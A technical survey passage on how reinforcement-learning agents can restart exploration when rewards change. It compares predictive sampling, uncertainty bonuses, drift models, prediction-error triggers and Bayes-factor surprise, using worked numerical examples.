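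Their main example is a choice between two coins, where heads pays $1 and tails pays nothing. The agent knows that the first coin lands heads 99% of the time. The second coin always lands the same way, and is equally likely to be an all-heads or an all-tails coin. Before each new toss, there is a 99% chance that someone secretly replaces the second coin with another of this kind. One toss reveals which way the current second coin lands, but that coin will almost certainly be gone by the next toss. The best policy is to toss the first coin every time, which earns an average of 99 cents per toss.

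Thompson sampling, a widely used exploration method, does much worse. At each step, it draws one plausible average reward for each action from its current beliefs and takes the action with the highest draw. It draws 0.99 for the first coin and either 0 or 1 for the second, so it tosses the second coin on nearly half the steps and earns at most about 75 cents per step. Liu and colleagues show that versions of Thompson sampling with sliding windows, discounting or change detection also keep tossing the second coin. With many such coins, nearly all of which land tails, Thompson sampling earns no more than 2 cents per step.

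Their alternative, predictive sampling, asks what the agent would expect from an action now if it knew that action's future rewards. At each step, the agent

1. draws a plausible sequence of future rewards for every action from its current beliefs,
2. calculates the reward it would expect from each action now if that sequence were true, and
3. takes the action with the highest expected reward.

Suppose the agent samples a future in which the second coin's next toss lands heads. The coin will probably have been replaced by then, so this result raises the chance of heads on the current toss only from 0.5 to 0.505. If the sampled toss lands tails, the chance falls to 0.495. Both are well below 0.99, so the agent never tosses the second coin.

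If replacements happen once in 1,000 steps, the same calculation gives 0.9995 or 0.0005. The agent then tosses the second coin about half the time at first, and exploration makes sense. A coin that lands heads keeps landing heads for 2,000 steps on average, because half of all replacements land the same way as the old coin. Over that time it earns about $20 more than the first coin, while a toss that lands tails costs 99 cents.

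In a fixed problem, information never goes out of date, and predictive sampling makes the same choices as Thompson sampling. Liu and colleagues report that it did better than Thompson sampling in every changing environment they simulated. They prove that its regret grows at most with the square root of T times the total information that helps to predict future rewards. When little of what an agent could learn stays useful, the agent can lose little by not learning it.

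Predictive sampling depends on a probability model of how the rewards change. In the coin example, the agent knows the replacement rate and what kinds of coin can appear. An agent facing B would need similar beliefs about how often B's reward changes and how long each change lasts, and wrong beliefs could lead it to stop checking B. The method also does not scale efficiently to large problems, according to a follow-up paper, *Non-Stationary Contextual Bandit Learning via Neural Predictive Ensemble Sampling* (2023), which adapts the idea to neural networks.

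## Can an agent's uncertainty about its values restart exploration?

A time-based bonus sends the agent back to B after a long enough gap, regardless of how much it knows about B. An agent could instead track how precise its estimates are and try B whenever B's true value could plausibly exceed A's. Many strong exploration methods for fixed tasks work this way. But they can restart exploration after a change only if the agent's uncertainty about B rises again, which doesn't happen in the standard models.

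### Exploring until the estimate is precise

In our two-action example, A's average reward is 0.6 and B's is 0.4. Suppose each reward from B is either 0 or 1, which gives individual rewards a variance σ² of 0.24. The agent knows this variance, assumes that B's average never changes, and starts with no opinion about what that average is. In a Gaussian model, its belief after n tries is a bell curve around the average of the rewards so far, with variance

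$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

Statisticians call this belief the posterior. Its standard deviation, 0.49/√n, measures the agent's epistemic uncertainty about B.

An optimistic agent like UCB can use two standard deviations as its bonus, while Thompson sampling draws a plausible value for each action from that action's bell curve. The table shows how each method's treatment of B changes as evidence accumulates. For simplicity, the agent already knows A's average exactly.

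| Tries of B | Standard deviation | Optimistic bound for B | Chance that Thompson sampling picks B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.155 | 0.71 | 10% |
| 24 | 0.100 | 0.60 | 2% |
| 100 | 0.049 | 0.50 | 0.002% |
| 1,000 | 0.0155 | 0.43 | about 10⁻³⁸ |

After 24 tries, B's bound has dropped to A's 0.6 and the optimistic agent stops trying B.

The bonus should cover only the agent's uncertainty about an action's average reward. *Exploration via Epistemic Value Estimation* (Schmitt, Shawe-Taylor and van Hasselt, 2023) points out that an agent whose bonus also covered the randomness of individual outcomes would keep choosing the noisiest action. B's individual rewards have a standard deviation of 0.49, so such a bonus would keep B's bound at 1.38 no matter how often the agent tried B.

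A neural network doesn't count tries, so the agent needs another measure of uncertainty. A common choice is an ensemble, a group of networks that start from different random weights and often train on different samples of the data. They tend to agree where the data determine the answer and to disagree elsewhere. For E networks with estimates Q_e and an average estimate μ, the ensemble variance is

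$$L(s,a) = \frac{1}{E-1}\sum_{e=1}^{E}\bigl(Q_e(s,a)-\mu(s,a)\bigr)^2$$

If five networks estimate B's value as 0.38, 0.39, 0.40, 0.41 and 0.42, the variance of their estimates is 0.00025 and the standard deviation is about 0.016, close to the Gaussian model's figure after 1,000 tries.

*SEREN* (Yu, Mguni and colleagues, 2022) uses this variance to decide when to explore. Its agent has one policy that pursues reward and another that tries to reduce the ensemble variance, and a switch chooses which one acts. Each exploratory action incurs a fixed penalty, so the agent explores only where it expects to learn enough to outweigh that penalty. In a small grid world with a reward only at the goal, a DQN agent with this switch learned to reach the goal within 100 episodes, while plain DQN still had no sensible route after 150.

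Schmitt and colleagues replaced the ensemble with a single network and an approximate bell curve over all its parameters. At the start of each episode, the agent draws a set of parameters from this curve and acts greedily with them. One test was Deep Sea, a 30-by-30 grid in which only one of about 537 million move sequences leads to a treasure. The agent found the treasure in more than 70% of 10,000 episodes, while DQN failed. On a wider set of exploration tests, the agent did about as well as an ensemble of 20 networks while using a twentieth as many parameters.

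### New rewards make the agent more certain

These methods reduce exploration as evidence accumulates, which assumes that the evidence stays valid. Suppose the agent has tried B 1,000 times when B's average reward rises to 0.9. The agent still estimates B's value at 0.4, with a standard deviation of 0.0155, so B's optimistic bound is 0.43 and the agent stays with A. A Thompson draw for B would have to land 13 standard deviations above the estimate to beat A.

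Now suppose someone forces the agent to try B 100 more times, with an average reward of 0.9. The estimate rises to 0.445, but the standard deviation falls to 0.0148. The agent is more confident than before, although B's true average is 31 standard deviations above the estimate. This happens because σ²/n depends on the number of rewards, not their values. The model assumes that all 1,100 rewards share one unchanging average, so each new reward reduces the agent's uncertainty about that average, however surprising the reward is.

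Letting the agent also estimate the noise hardly helps in this example. The variance of all 1,100 rewards is 0.247 instead of 0.24. This gives the value estimate a standard deviation of 0.0150, which is still lower than before the surprise.

The neural methods make the same assumption in other forms. In the method of Schmitt and colleagues, the width of the bell curve includes a factor that shrinks with the square root of the agent's total steps, falling to a tenth between step 10,000 and step 1,000,000. Large prediction errors, if anything, make the curve narrower, because the algorithm divides each parameter's width by the typical size of its recent gradients, which grow with the error.

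Yu and colleagues prove that the number of switches to exploration goes to zero as the ensemble variance does, assuming the environment's statistics stay the same. Their tasks never change, and the "non-stationary reward" they discuss is the exploring policy's own reward, which changes because the uncertainty falls during training.

### Letting uncertainty grow with time

The repair is to drop the assumption of a fixed average. Suppose the agent instead believes that B's average moves by a small random amount at every step, with variance q. If v is the agent's current variance for B, then at every step

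$$v \leftarrow v + q$$

and after each try of B with reward r, the agent also updates

$$K = \frac{v}{v+\sigma^2}, \qquad Q(B) \leftarrow Q(B) + K\,[\,r - Q(B)\,], \qquad v \leftarrow (1-K)\,v$$

This is a simple Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a changing quantity from noisy measurements. K acts as a step size that the agent calculates from its uncertainty. As time passes, v increases, but surprising rewards still don't increase it.

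After 1,000 tries under the old model, v is 0.00024. B's bound reaches 0.6 when two standard deviations equal 0.2, which requires a variance of 0.01. With q = 0.00001, that takes

$$\frac{0.01 - 0.00024}{0.00001} = 976$$

steps without a try. If the agent also expected A to drift, A's own bound would settle near 0.68, and B's would need about 1,900 steps to catch up. We keep A's average known.

Once drift accounts for most of the variance, B's bonus after τ untried steps is about 2√(qτ), which has the same form as the bonus in Dyna-Q+. But after a try, Dyna-Q+ resets its timer to zero, as though one reward were enough to learn everything about B. In the drift model, one noisy reward lowers the variance by only 4%, from 0.01 to 0.0096, and drift restores that in 40 steps. So only the first wait is long, and afterwards the agent tries B every 40 steps. This loses 0.005 in reward per step, as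 much as constant exploration with ε = 0.05.

In return, the drift model reacts faster. If B rises to 0.9 just after one of the regular checks, the agent returns to B within 40 steps. A reward of 0.9 then raises B's estimate to 0.42 and leaves its bound at 0.616, still above A's 0.6, so the agent keeps taking B. It loses about 12 units of reward, compared with 58 for the ε-greedy agent. These figures treat every reward as equal to its average. With actual rewards of 0 or 1, the waits vary, and a single 0 at a check delays the next check by about 200 steps.

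The agent has to get q from somewhere. The table shows how its behaviour depends on that number.

| q | First check of B | Later checks | Standing cost per step | Loss if B rises just after a later check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | after 98 steps | every 4 steps | 0.05 | 1 |
| 0.00001 | after 976 steps | every 40 steps | 0.005 | 12 |
| 0.000001 | after 9,760 steps | every 400 steps | 0.0005 | 120 |
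| 0.0000001 | after 97,600 steps | every 4,000 steps | 0.00005 | 1,200 |

If q is too large, the agent keeps checking an action that hasn't changed. It also gives recent rewards too much weight, so its estimates follow the noise. If q is too small, it behaves almost like the fixed-average model and may miss a rise for most of a run. For a single rise at a random moment in a million steps, the best q is about 0.00000035. The agent then loses about 350 units in total, compared with about 1,100 for the best constant ε. But finding that q requires knowing how often B changes, as choosing ε did.

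The agent can't easily learn q for B from experience either, because it would have to try B repeatedly to see how much its average reward changes. It could use A's drift as a guide, but B's rewards may drift at a different rate.

The drift model also assumes small Gaussian changes at every step, whereas the reward in our example jumps once. A jump of 0.5 once in 25,000 steps has an average squared change of 0.00001 per step, so that value of q matches the overall amount of change. Under the Gaussian model, though, a jump of 0.5 in one step would be 158 standard deviations. The agent still finds the rise, because its checks don't depend on how the change happened, but it updates its estimate more slowly than an agent whose model allowed for jumps. And after 100,000 steps without trying B, the model gives B a standard deviation of 1, although B's average can't leave the range from 0 to 1. A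 model in which rewards tend to return to a long-run average would limit this growth.

### Neural estimates in visited and unvisited states

Neural uncertainty estimates roughly track how often an action has been tried. Schmitt and colleagues collected 100 random episodes in Deep Sea and compared the agent's uncertainty about each action with how often it had taken that action. Uncertainty was by far highest for actions the agent had never taken, and mostly fell as the number of tries rose.

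Filos, Vértes and colleagues (2022), in *Model-Value Inconsistency as a Signal for Epistemic Uncertainty*, found a similar pattern without an ensemble of networks. Their agent has one value function and one learned model of the environment. It can estimate a state's value directly from the value function, or use the model to simulate one or more steps and add the predicted rewards to the value of the state it expects to reach. If the model and the value function are both accurate, these estimates agree. In a small grid world whose training data left out one corner, the estimates disagreed more in that corner than in the visited cells. In five video games, disagreement was low on the levels used for training and higher on new ones.

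These tests compare familiar states with states the agent has never seen. B is familiar, since the agent tried it 1,000 times before its reward changed. A network calculates its uncertainty from its input and parameters, and a rise in B's reward changes neither until the agent tries B again. Training on A may shift the network's outputs for B, but those shifts contain no information about B's new reward. Filos and colleagues' measure has the same limitation, because a model and a value function that both learned from old rewards can agree perfectly on the old value.

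The same problem affects methods that detect unfamiliar inputs. In *Uncertainty-based Out-of-Distribution Classification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Sedlmeier, Gabor and colleagues modified two environments after training so that their agents met new kinds of states. Ensembles flagged these states reliably, unlike a method based on dropout, which switches off random parts of a network and measures how much its output varies. An ensemble could therefore flag a new obstacle in a maze, but it has no unfamiliar input to detect when only the reward changes.

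After the agent tries B, an ensemble's response depends on how its members share the data. Suppose all five members from before, with estimates from 0.38 to 0.42, update their table entries with α = 0.1 after a reward of 0.9. Each estimate moves a tenth of the way to 0.9, so the gaps between them shrink by a tenth and the variance falls from 0.00025 to 0.0002. The variance would fall by the same amount after an unsurprising reward of 0.4, so, as in the Gaussian model, it doesn't depend on how surprising the reward is.

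If only some members learn from each reward, a surprising reward can raise the variance. Sedlmeier and colleagues used ensembles like this, in which each member saw a given step with a probability of 0.7, as well as ensembles in which every member saw every step. If the members at 0.38, 0.40 and 0.41 learn from the 0.9 and the other two don't, the variance triples to about 0.00074. Even then, B's optimistic bound is only 0.48, so a single surprising try would not bring the agent back to B.

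None of these experiments changed the rewards and then tracked the uncertainty, so they don't show whether large networks follow this arithmetic when rewards change. The closest test of uncertainty-guided learning in a changing environment changes the dynamics rather than the rewards.

### Evidential PPO

Akgül and colleagues expected uncertainty estimates to help in two ways after a change. Higher uncertainty would keep the critic, PPO's value network, learning and so protect it from loss of plasticity. It would also direct the agent towards states where its value estimates were uncertain.

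Their critic outputs four numbers for each state instead of one. These are a value estimate and three numbers that determine a noise variance v and an amount of evidence ν. The total variance of the value is

$$v + \frac{v}{\nu}$$

where v is the aleatoric part and v/ν the epistemic part. This resembles σ²/n, with ν in place of the number of tries. However, the network learns v and ν from data instead of counting, so v can rise and ν can fall after a change. In principle, this critic can lose confidence in a state that it knew well.

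Evidential PPO adds a bonus to each action's advantage, which is the amount by which the action turned out better than the critic expected. The bonus is κ standard deviations, where κ is a small constant. The experimenters tested two ways of calculating the standard deviation, only one of which treats estimates over different numbers of steps as independent. They also tested the new critic with κ = 0 to separate its effect from that of the bonus. The other baselines were ordinary PPO and PFO, a PPO variant that limits how quickly the network's internal features change.

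The agents controlled two simulated robots, Ant and Half-Cheetah, and the conditions changed every 500,000 steps. In one group of tests, the floor's friction rose or fell between 0.5 and 4.0 in increments of 0.25. In the other, selected joints lost a quarter of their strength at a time until they stopped working, then recovered in the same way. The table gives the average return throughout training, over 15 runs of each test.

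| Agent | Changing friction (4 tests) | Failing joints (10 tests) |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 2,406 | 2,133 |
| PFO | 2,279 | 2,184 |
| Evidential critic, no bonus | 2,658 | 2,643 |
| Evidential critic, correlated bonus | 2,962 | 2,781 |
| Evidential critic, independent bonus | 2,908 | 2,828 |

With failing joints, most of the gain over PPO came from the critic. It added 510 points without any bonus, and the better bonus added another 185. Under changing friction, the critic added 252 and the better bonus 304. The bonus didn't help when both of Ant's back legs failed, where the critic scored 2,203 without it and about 2,100 with either version. On Ant with decreasing friction, the differences among the five agents were small compared with the uncertainty in the results.

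The bonus also had a tuning advantage, because Akgül and colleagues chose κ separately for each test, based on three extra runs. They acknowledge that the method is sensitive to κ.

The experiment shows that evidential PPO can adapt well to changed dynamics, but it provides only indirect evidence for the proposed mechanism. The team compared returns and did not check whether the uncertainty estimates were accurate. The evidential critic could also learn better because it trains with a different loss function from PPO's. Its bonus uses the total variance, including aleatoric variance (noise), which makes up five sixths of the total at ν = 5, the average value under the critic's starting assumptions.

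The reward function stayed the same throughout. New friction or a weak joint affects almost every step a walking robot takes, so the agent gets evidence of the change without exploring. An agent that takes A gets no such evidence when B's reward rises.

In the two-action example, A and B would receive the same bonus, because the bonus depends on the critic's uncertainty about states and both actions share a single state. The bonus also applies only to actions the agent has already taken, so a PPO agent would have to choose B through its ordinary randomness before it could learn anything about B.

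### Exploring where the policy is uncertain

*A Novel Framework for Uncertainty-Driven Adaptive Exploration* (Bakopoulos and Chalkiadakis, 2026) addresses when to explore within an episode. Suppose an agent has learned the first 100 moves of a long route and needs to find the next one. With four possible actions and ε = 0.05, it leaves the known route with a probability of 0.0375 at each step, so it completes all 100 moves only about 2% of the time. It would do better to follow the known moves exactly and explore once it reaches unfamiliar states.

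In their framework, ADEU, the agent draws its action a from a distribution D:

$$a \sim D\bigl(\pi(s),\, g(f(s))\bigr)$$

The distribution is centred on the current policy's action π(s). Its spread depends on an uncertainty measure f(s), which a function g keeps within limits. A robot, for example, adds little noise to the policy's action in familiar states and more elsewhere. Designers can use any measure for f, including visit counts or disagreement within an ensemble.

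The researchers tested ADEU on a Frozen Lake grid of 1,500 by 1,500 cells with a single safe route. Using visit counts as its measure of uncertainty, ADEU learned the route in 4,515 episodes. An optimistic ensemble took 16,800 episodes, and an ε-greedy agent never learned the route.

Experiments on six simulated robot tasks compared versions of ADEU that used different uncertainty measures, including ensemble disagreement and the error of a network trained to recognize familiar states. On every task, at least one of these two versions did better than all the other methods. But the ensemble version earned less reward than constant noise on three tasks, including Walker2d, where it averaged 413 against 564. The benefit therefore depends on how well the measure suits the task.

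None of these tasks changes during training. The theory even assumes that once the agent has found the best action in a state, it has no further reason to explore there. In our example, the agent would then never try B again.

The measures of uncertainty don't prompt the agent to retry B when its reward rises either. The two-action problem has only one state, so every step with A adds to the state's visit count and reduces exploration of B. The ensemble version measures disagreement about the action the policy already prefers, which is A. That disagreement might increase if A's reward fell, but it wouldn't if B's rose.

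Two features of ADEU could lead an agent back to B regardless of its uncertainty about B. In the robot tests, g kept the noise setting at or above 0.1, half its maximum of 0.2. The agents also explored at a constant rate in 10% or 30% of their episodes, depending on the version. Both features work like an ε that never reaches zero. Since the framework accepts any measure of uncertainty, a designer could also give it one that grows with time, such as the drift model's variance for B, but Bakopoulos and Chalkiadakis did not test this.

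### Handing control to a person

A robot working near people, or a controller in a power plant, can't safely respond to uncertainty by trying unfamiliar actions. Sedlmeier and colleagues suggest handing control to a human supervisor when an agent meets a situation unlike those in its training. Bakopoulos and Chalkiadakis mention an earlier method in which an agent estimates its uncertainty with a measure similar to ensemble disagreement and asks a mentor for advice when it is uncertain.

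The threshold for asking determines how practical this is. Sedlmeier and colleagues propose setting it at the average uncertainty on familiar data plus one standard deviation. If those uncertainties followed a bell curve, about 16% of familiar situations would exceed the threshold. An agent that made 10,000 decisions a day, all in familiar situations, would then call its supervisor about 1,600 times a day. A higher threshold would reduce these calls, but the agent would also fail to ask for help more often when it needed it.

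Handing control to the supervisor can also supply the missing data. If the supervisor chooses B five times after its reward rises, a Q-learning agent with α = 0.1 learns enough to prefer it. But an agent whose uncertainty about B is low has no reason to ask unless it uses the drift model, and those requests would take up the supervisor's time. With q = 0.00001, checking every 40 steps would mean 25,000 requests in a million steps.

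An agent can also use uncertainty as a reason to avoid an action. Filos and colleagues tested agents that subtracted a multiple of the disagreement from each value, instead of adding it to encourage exploration. In their small grid world, this policy coped well when the experimenters made the agent's moves much more random than in training.

Bakopoulos and Chalkiadakis tried to combine the two in a version of the large Frozen Lake with dangerous cells. Their agents had practised a safe policy near those cells beforehand. One agent explored according to visit counts and earned an average reward of 59,865, with 0.01 safety violations per episode. Another considered only the expected danger and had no violations, but earned 7. A third explored less where the expected danger was high and more where its uncertainty was high. It also had no violations and earned 19,255, about a third of the first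 agent's reward.

The dangers in this test stayed in place. If a dangerous cell became safe, the cautious agents would have little chance of finding out, because they explore least where they expect danger. Their estimate of the danger would then be out of date, like the estimate for B, and someone would have to test the cell under supervision to correct it.

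## Can prediction errors restart exploration?

Uncertainty estimates failed to restart exploration partly because more data always reduced them. Suppose an agent in our two-action example has taken A 39,000 times, with rewards of 0 or 1 that averaged 0.6. The standard error of its estimate is about 0.0025. If A's average reward then drops to 0.2, the standard error keeps shrinking, even though rewards are now 0.4 below the agent's forecast on average.

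Prediction errors can therefore grow even where the agent has plenty of data. By contrast, an action the agent has never tried has high epistemic uncertainty but produces no prediction errors until the agent takes it.

Reactive Exploration adds prediction errors to the reward. Other methods leave the reward unchanged and use the errors to determine when the agent explores.

### Raising ε after a large update

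Tokic (2010), in *Adaptive ε-greedy Exploration in Reinforcement Learning Based on Value Differences*, gives each state its own ε, which starts at 1. Each Q-learning update changes an action value by ΔQ, the step size times the prediction error. The agent converts this change into a number between 0 and 1,

$$f = \frac{1 - e^{-|\Delta Q|/c}}{1 + e^{-|\Delta Q|/c}}$$

and then moves ε towards it:

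$$\varepsilon \leftarrow \delta f + (1-\delta)\,\varepsilon$$

The constant c sets how large a change has to be before it counts. The weight δ sets how quickly ε responds. Tokic suggests setting δ to one divided by the number of actions, which is 1/2 in our example.

Suppose every reward equals its average, c is 0.02 and ε has dropped to zero. When A falls to 0.2, the first error is −0.4. With α = 0.1, the estimate changes by 0.04, so f is 0.76 and ε rises to 0.38. If the agent takes A twice more, ε reaches 0.61. Once the estimates are right again, f is zero and ε halves at every step.

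The method needs a step size that doesn't shrink. If the agent used plain averages, the same error would change A's estimate by only 0.4/39,000, and ε would barely change.

Tokic tested the method on bandit problems with fixed average rewards. In these preliminary results, it was less sensitive to its settings than ε-greedy or softmax choice. Tokic did not test whether ε rises usefully after the average rewards change.

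### Comparing a value with what followed

In longer tasks, a single step may say little about whether a forecast was right. Pîslar, Szepesvari and colleagues (2021), in *When should agents explore?*, use an error that covers k steps, the value-promise discrepancy:

$$D = \Bigl|\,V(s_{t-k}) - \sum_{i=1}^{k}\gamma^{\,i-1} r_{t-k+i} - \gamma^k V(s_t)\Bigr|$$

V(s) is the agent's estimate of the value of state s. The formula takes the estimate from k steps ago and subtracts the rewards received since then and the discounted value of the current state. (The paper's printed formula discounts the rewards in reverse order, which makes little difference over a few steps at its discount factor of 0.997.)

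Suppose an agent with γ = 0.9 estimated a value of 5 three steps ago. It has since received rewards of 0, 0 and 1, and it values its current state at 4. The discounted rewards and current value add up to 0.81 + 2.92 = 3.73, so the discrepancy is 1.27.

Whether 1.27 is large depends on the game and the stage of training, so a fixed threshold would be impractical. Pîslar and colleagues use a rule they call homeostasis, which adjusts to the signal's recent range. The designer chooses a target rate ρ, such as 0.01. At each step, the agent

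1. updates a running mean and variance of the discrepancy,
2. calculates z, the number of standard deviations by which the current discrepancy exceeds the mean,
3. updates a running mean of e^z, and
4. starts exploring with probability ρ·e^z divided by that running mean, up to a maximum of 1.

If the discrepancies follow a bell curve, the mean of e^z is about 1.65. With ρ = 0.01, an average discrepancy then has a 0.6% chance of triggering exploration, and one three standard deviations above average has a 12% chance. The overall rate stays near 1%.

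The team added this switch to R2D2, the agent with memory used in the churn experiments, and trained it on seven Atari games with three runs each. Each time the switch triggered, the agent explored for several steps, either at random or by seeking novel screens. Agents that explored for part of an episode did better overall than both an ε-greedy agent with ε = 0.01 and agents that either explored or exploited for a whole episode.

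The evidence that the discrepancy indicates good times to explore is weaker. In the main comparison, Frostbite was the only game in which a trigger based on the discrepancy clearly beat a "blind" one that ignored the agent's estimates. In Phoenix, when exploration was random, only a blind trigger got the agent out of a poor strategy. In preliminary tests, a trigger based on disagreement between two value estimates seemed slightly better than one based on the discrepancy.

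*VDSC* (Captari, Sasso and Sabatelli, 2024) adds a second signal because a discrepancy does not show whether a state is new. The agent compresses each screen into a 256-bit code that similar screens tend to share, and counts how often each code has appeared. The second signal is 1/√n, where n is that count. A homeostasis rule turns each signal into a probability, and the agent explores with the average of the two probabilities. If the discrepancy gives 0.2% and the count gives 5%, the agent takes a random action with probability 2.6%.

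They tested VDSC with Rainbow, a successor of DQN, on four Atari games, again with three runs each. On Frostbite and Gravitar, two games that are hard to explore, VDSC did better than ε-greedy, softmax and a method that adds noise to the network's weights. In both games, combining the two signals also worked better than using either one alone. In Frostbite, the VDSC and ε-greedy agents both explored on about 1% of steps, so VDSC's gain probably came from exploring at better times.

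VDSC's printed formula for the discrepancy omits the absolute value, which could matter after rewards change. Taken literally, the formula gives a negative signal when rewards are better than expected, making exploration less likely.

Rewards stayed fixed in every game in both studies. Homeostasis may even suppress the response to a lasting change, because it adjusts to persistently large errors. With ρ = 0.01, its running averages cover about 10,000 steps in the version by Pîslar and colleagues and about 500 in VDSC.

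### Ordinary noise looks like surprise

If A's rewards are either 0 or 1 and average 0.6, even a perfect estimate of that average produces an error at every step. The error is 0.4 after a reward of 1 and −0.6 after a reward of 0, so its average size is 0.48. The table shows how little the agent can learn about changes from the average error size. It also gives the average of Tokic's f for α = 0.1 and c = 0.02, which is the level ε moves towards while the agent updates A.

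| Situation | Average size of A's errors | Average f |
|---|---|---|
| A pays 0.6, estimate correct | 0.48 | 0.82 |
| A has just fallen to 0.2, estimate still 0.6 | 0.56 | 0.88 |
| A pays 0.2, estimate correct | 0.32 | 0.56 |
| A pays 0.6, B has just risen to 0.9 | 0.48 | 0.82 |

With these settings, ε stays near 0.82 when nothing changes. The agent takes B on 41% of steps and loses 0.082 in reward per step, 16 times as much as with ε = 0.05. A larger c reduces this loss but further weakens the response to a change. With c = 1, ε settles near 0.024 and the fall in A's reward raises the average f only to 0.028, so the method behaves like ordinary ε-greedy choice with a nearly constant ε.

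Homeostasis limits the reward lost to exploration but doesn't remove the noise from the signal. With ρ = 0.01 and a one-step discrepancy, the agent explores 2.1% of the time after a reward of 0 from A and 0.3% of the time after a reward of 1. When A's mean reward falls to 0.2, zeros become more common, but the average exploration rate rises only from 1% to 1.7%.

Methods that reward errors directly have the same problem. *Learning to Explore in Diverse Reward Settings* (2025) trains a separate exploration policy whose reward is the absolute prediction error. In our example, this policy would keep earning about 0.48 per step by taking A. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) analyses agents that earn a reward of −log₂ q for an observation to which they had assigned probability q. Such an agent prefers to keep a random display switched on even after it knows the display's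 probabilities. Taking A would earn this agent an average of 0.97 per step indefinitely.

The signs of the errors are more informative than their sizes. A's errors relative to the old estimate of 0.6 average zero before the fall and −0.4 after it. The standard error of an average over 25 rewards is about 0.1 before the fall, so a shift of 0.4 is easy to detect. The calibrated tests in the next section build on comparisons like this.

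### An option the agent doesn't try produces no errors

If B rises to 0.9 while the agent keeps taking A, the agent cannot detect the change from its prediction errors. The rewards from A follow the same distribution as before, and so does any signal calculated from them. Lowering a threshold, looking back over more steps or using a better model of the noise therefore doesn't help.

If every reward equals its average, the value-difference method has already reduced ε to practically zero, where it stays. If rewards are noisy, the agent finds B quickly, but only because the noise has kept it exploring. An agent with homeostasis also finds B eventually, because it explores at the target rate even when nothing is wrong. With ρ = 0.01 and random exploration one step at a time, it tries B once in 200 steps. Five tries take about 1,000 steps and lose about 300 units of reward, the same as with a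 constant ε of 0.01.

Once the agent happens to try B, prediction errors can speed up its switch to B. With exact rewards, the first try gives an error of 0.5, so f is 0.85 under the value-difference method and ε rises to 0.42. But each later step with A that gives no error halves ε. Over all later steps, the increase adds 0.85 random choices on average, of which 0.42 are B. This total doesn't depend on δ, since a smaller δ makes the increase smaller but longer. The agent needs four more tries of B to switch, so one error is usually not enough.

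The longer exploration periods that Pîslar and colleagues used would help here. If the surprise triggered ten random steps, the agent would have an 83% chance of trying B at least four more times. Something else would still have to make it try B the first time.

According to *What Neuroscience Can Teach AI About Learning in Continuously Changing Environments* (2025), animals keep exploring other options even when the rules of a task are stable, so they don't seem to wait for prediction errors before exploring. Such exploration makes sense if rewards occasionally change.

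### Errors the agent should expect

An agent can reduce false alarms by comparing an error with the noise it normally sees. Expected uncertainty comes from the known unreliability of a prediction in a familiar situation. Unexpected uncertainty arises when observations strongly violate the agent's expectations, as they may after an unannounced change. Dayan and Yu (2002) drew this distinction in *Expected and Unexpected Uncertainty*, as part of a theory of two brain chemicals, and Yu and Dayan (2005) developed the theory in more detail in *Uncertainty, Neuromodulation, and Attention*.

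For example, someone who checks the weather forecast every morning knows it is sometimes wrong. They have no reason to stop using it after one wrong forecast, but they might have one if its accuracy dropped sharply.

In the theory, acetylcholine signals expected uncertainty and norepinephrine signals unexpected uncertainty. Yu and Dayan illustrate it with a task in which a person sees several coloured arrows and has to predict whether a light will appear on the left or the right. One colour predicts the side with some reliability, and the experimenter sometimes switches to another colour without notice. Let a be the estimated chance that the current colour points the wrong way, and u the learner's doubt that this colour is still the right one. After a wrong prediction, the learner should assume a switch if

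$$u > \frac{a}{0.5 + a}$$

The 0.5 is the probability that an irrelevant arrow points the wrong way. If the colour is wrong only 1% of the time, a doubt of 2% is enough to conclude that the rule has changed. If it is wrong 30% of the time, the doubt must exceed 37.5%.

In a simulated run with two switches, the model generally tracked the right colour. It gave occasional false alarms when wrong predictions clustered by chance, mostly when the colour was unreliable. When Yu and Dayan halved the norepinephrine signal, the model noticed the first switch late and did not respond to the second. When they halved the acetylcholine signal instead, it underestimated the normal noise and kept detecting switches that had not happened.

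Expected uncertainty, which Yu and Dayan propose acetylcholine signals, includes epistemic as well as aleatoric uncertainty. They call the line between expected and unexpected uncertainty "rather blurred" because a learner with a good enough model of changes can come to expect them too.

### Bayes-factor surprise

Liakoni, Modirshanechi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning in Volatile Environments with the Bayes Factor Surprise*, give a more general formula. They assume that at each step, with a small probability p, the environment draws a new average reward from a known starting distribution. Otherwise the average stays the same. The surprise of a reward r is

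$$S = \frac{P(r \mid \text{starting belief})}{P(r \mid \text{current belief})}$$

This ratio measures how much better a learner with no experience would have predicted the reward. The probability that a change has just happened is then

$$g = \frac{mS}{1+mS}, \qquad m = \frac{p}{1-p}$$

The exact new belief is a mixture of the old belief, updated as usual with the new reward (weight 1 − g), and a fresh belief based only on the starting distribution and the new reward (weight g).

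Suppose p is 0.001 and every average reward between 0 and 1 is equally likely under the starting belief. The agent knows that A gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise. A reward of 0 then has a probability of 0.5 under the starting belief and 0.4 under the current one, so S is 1.25 and g is about 0.1%. The prediction error of −0.6 therefore hardly affects the agent's belief that nothing has changed.

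Suppose instead that A's rewards follow a bell curve centered on 0.6, with a standard deviation of 0.05. A reward of 0.4 gives an error of −0.2, which is four standard deviations. S is about 370 and g is 27%. This error is a third as large as the earlier one, but it is much stronger evidence of a change because the agent expects much less noise.

In the noisier case, the agent needs several surprising rewards in a row. If the change could have happened at any point during the streak, five zeros from A raise the probability of a change to about 3%, and ten zeros to about 61%. By symmetry, the same figures apply to a streak of ones from B if the agent had correctly learned that B's average reward was 0.4. After B's average rises to 0.9, ten tries all return 1 about a third of the time. The agent with plain averages needed 667 tries.

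The surprise still doesn't make the agent return to B, but the assumed rate of change could. If B's average has a 0.001 probability of changing at each step, then after the agent has gone 1,000 steps without trying B, there is a 63% chance that the average has changed at least once and a 25% chance that it now exceeds 0.6. An agent that used this belief to choose its actions would return to B even without a prediction error, much like one with the drift model. In both cases, the designer has to supply the rate.

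Liakoni and colleagues tested how accurately three approximate versions of the rule estimated a changing quantity, and found them more accurate than other approximate methods. They suggest applying the rule to reinforcement learning, but their results don't cover how an agent chooses what to try.

A single extreme reward may be an outlier rather than a sign of change. *Surprise Reduction and Nullification in Bayesian and Inverse Bayesian Inference* (2026) proposes that the learner provisionally loosen its beliefs after a surprising value, then keep or cancel the loosening depending on how surprising the next value is. In a simulated task with both outliers and lasting changes, no tested setting of the competing filters beat this method at both tracking changes and staying stable after outliers. This task also tested only estimation.

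### Recent tests with changing rewards

MORPHIN, which de la Rosa and colleagues tested on moving goals, uses single-step prediction errors only to set its learning rate, not to restart exploration.

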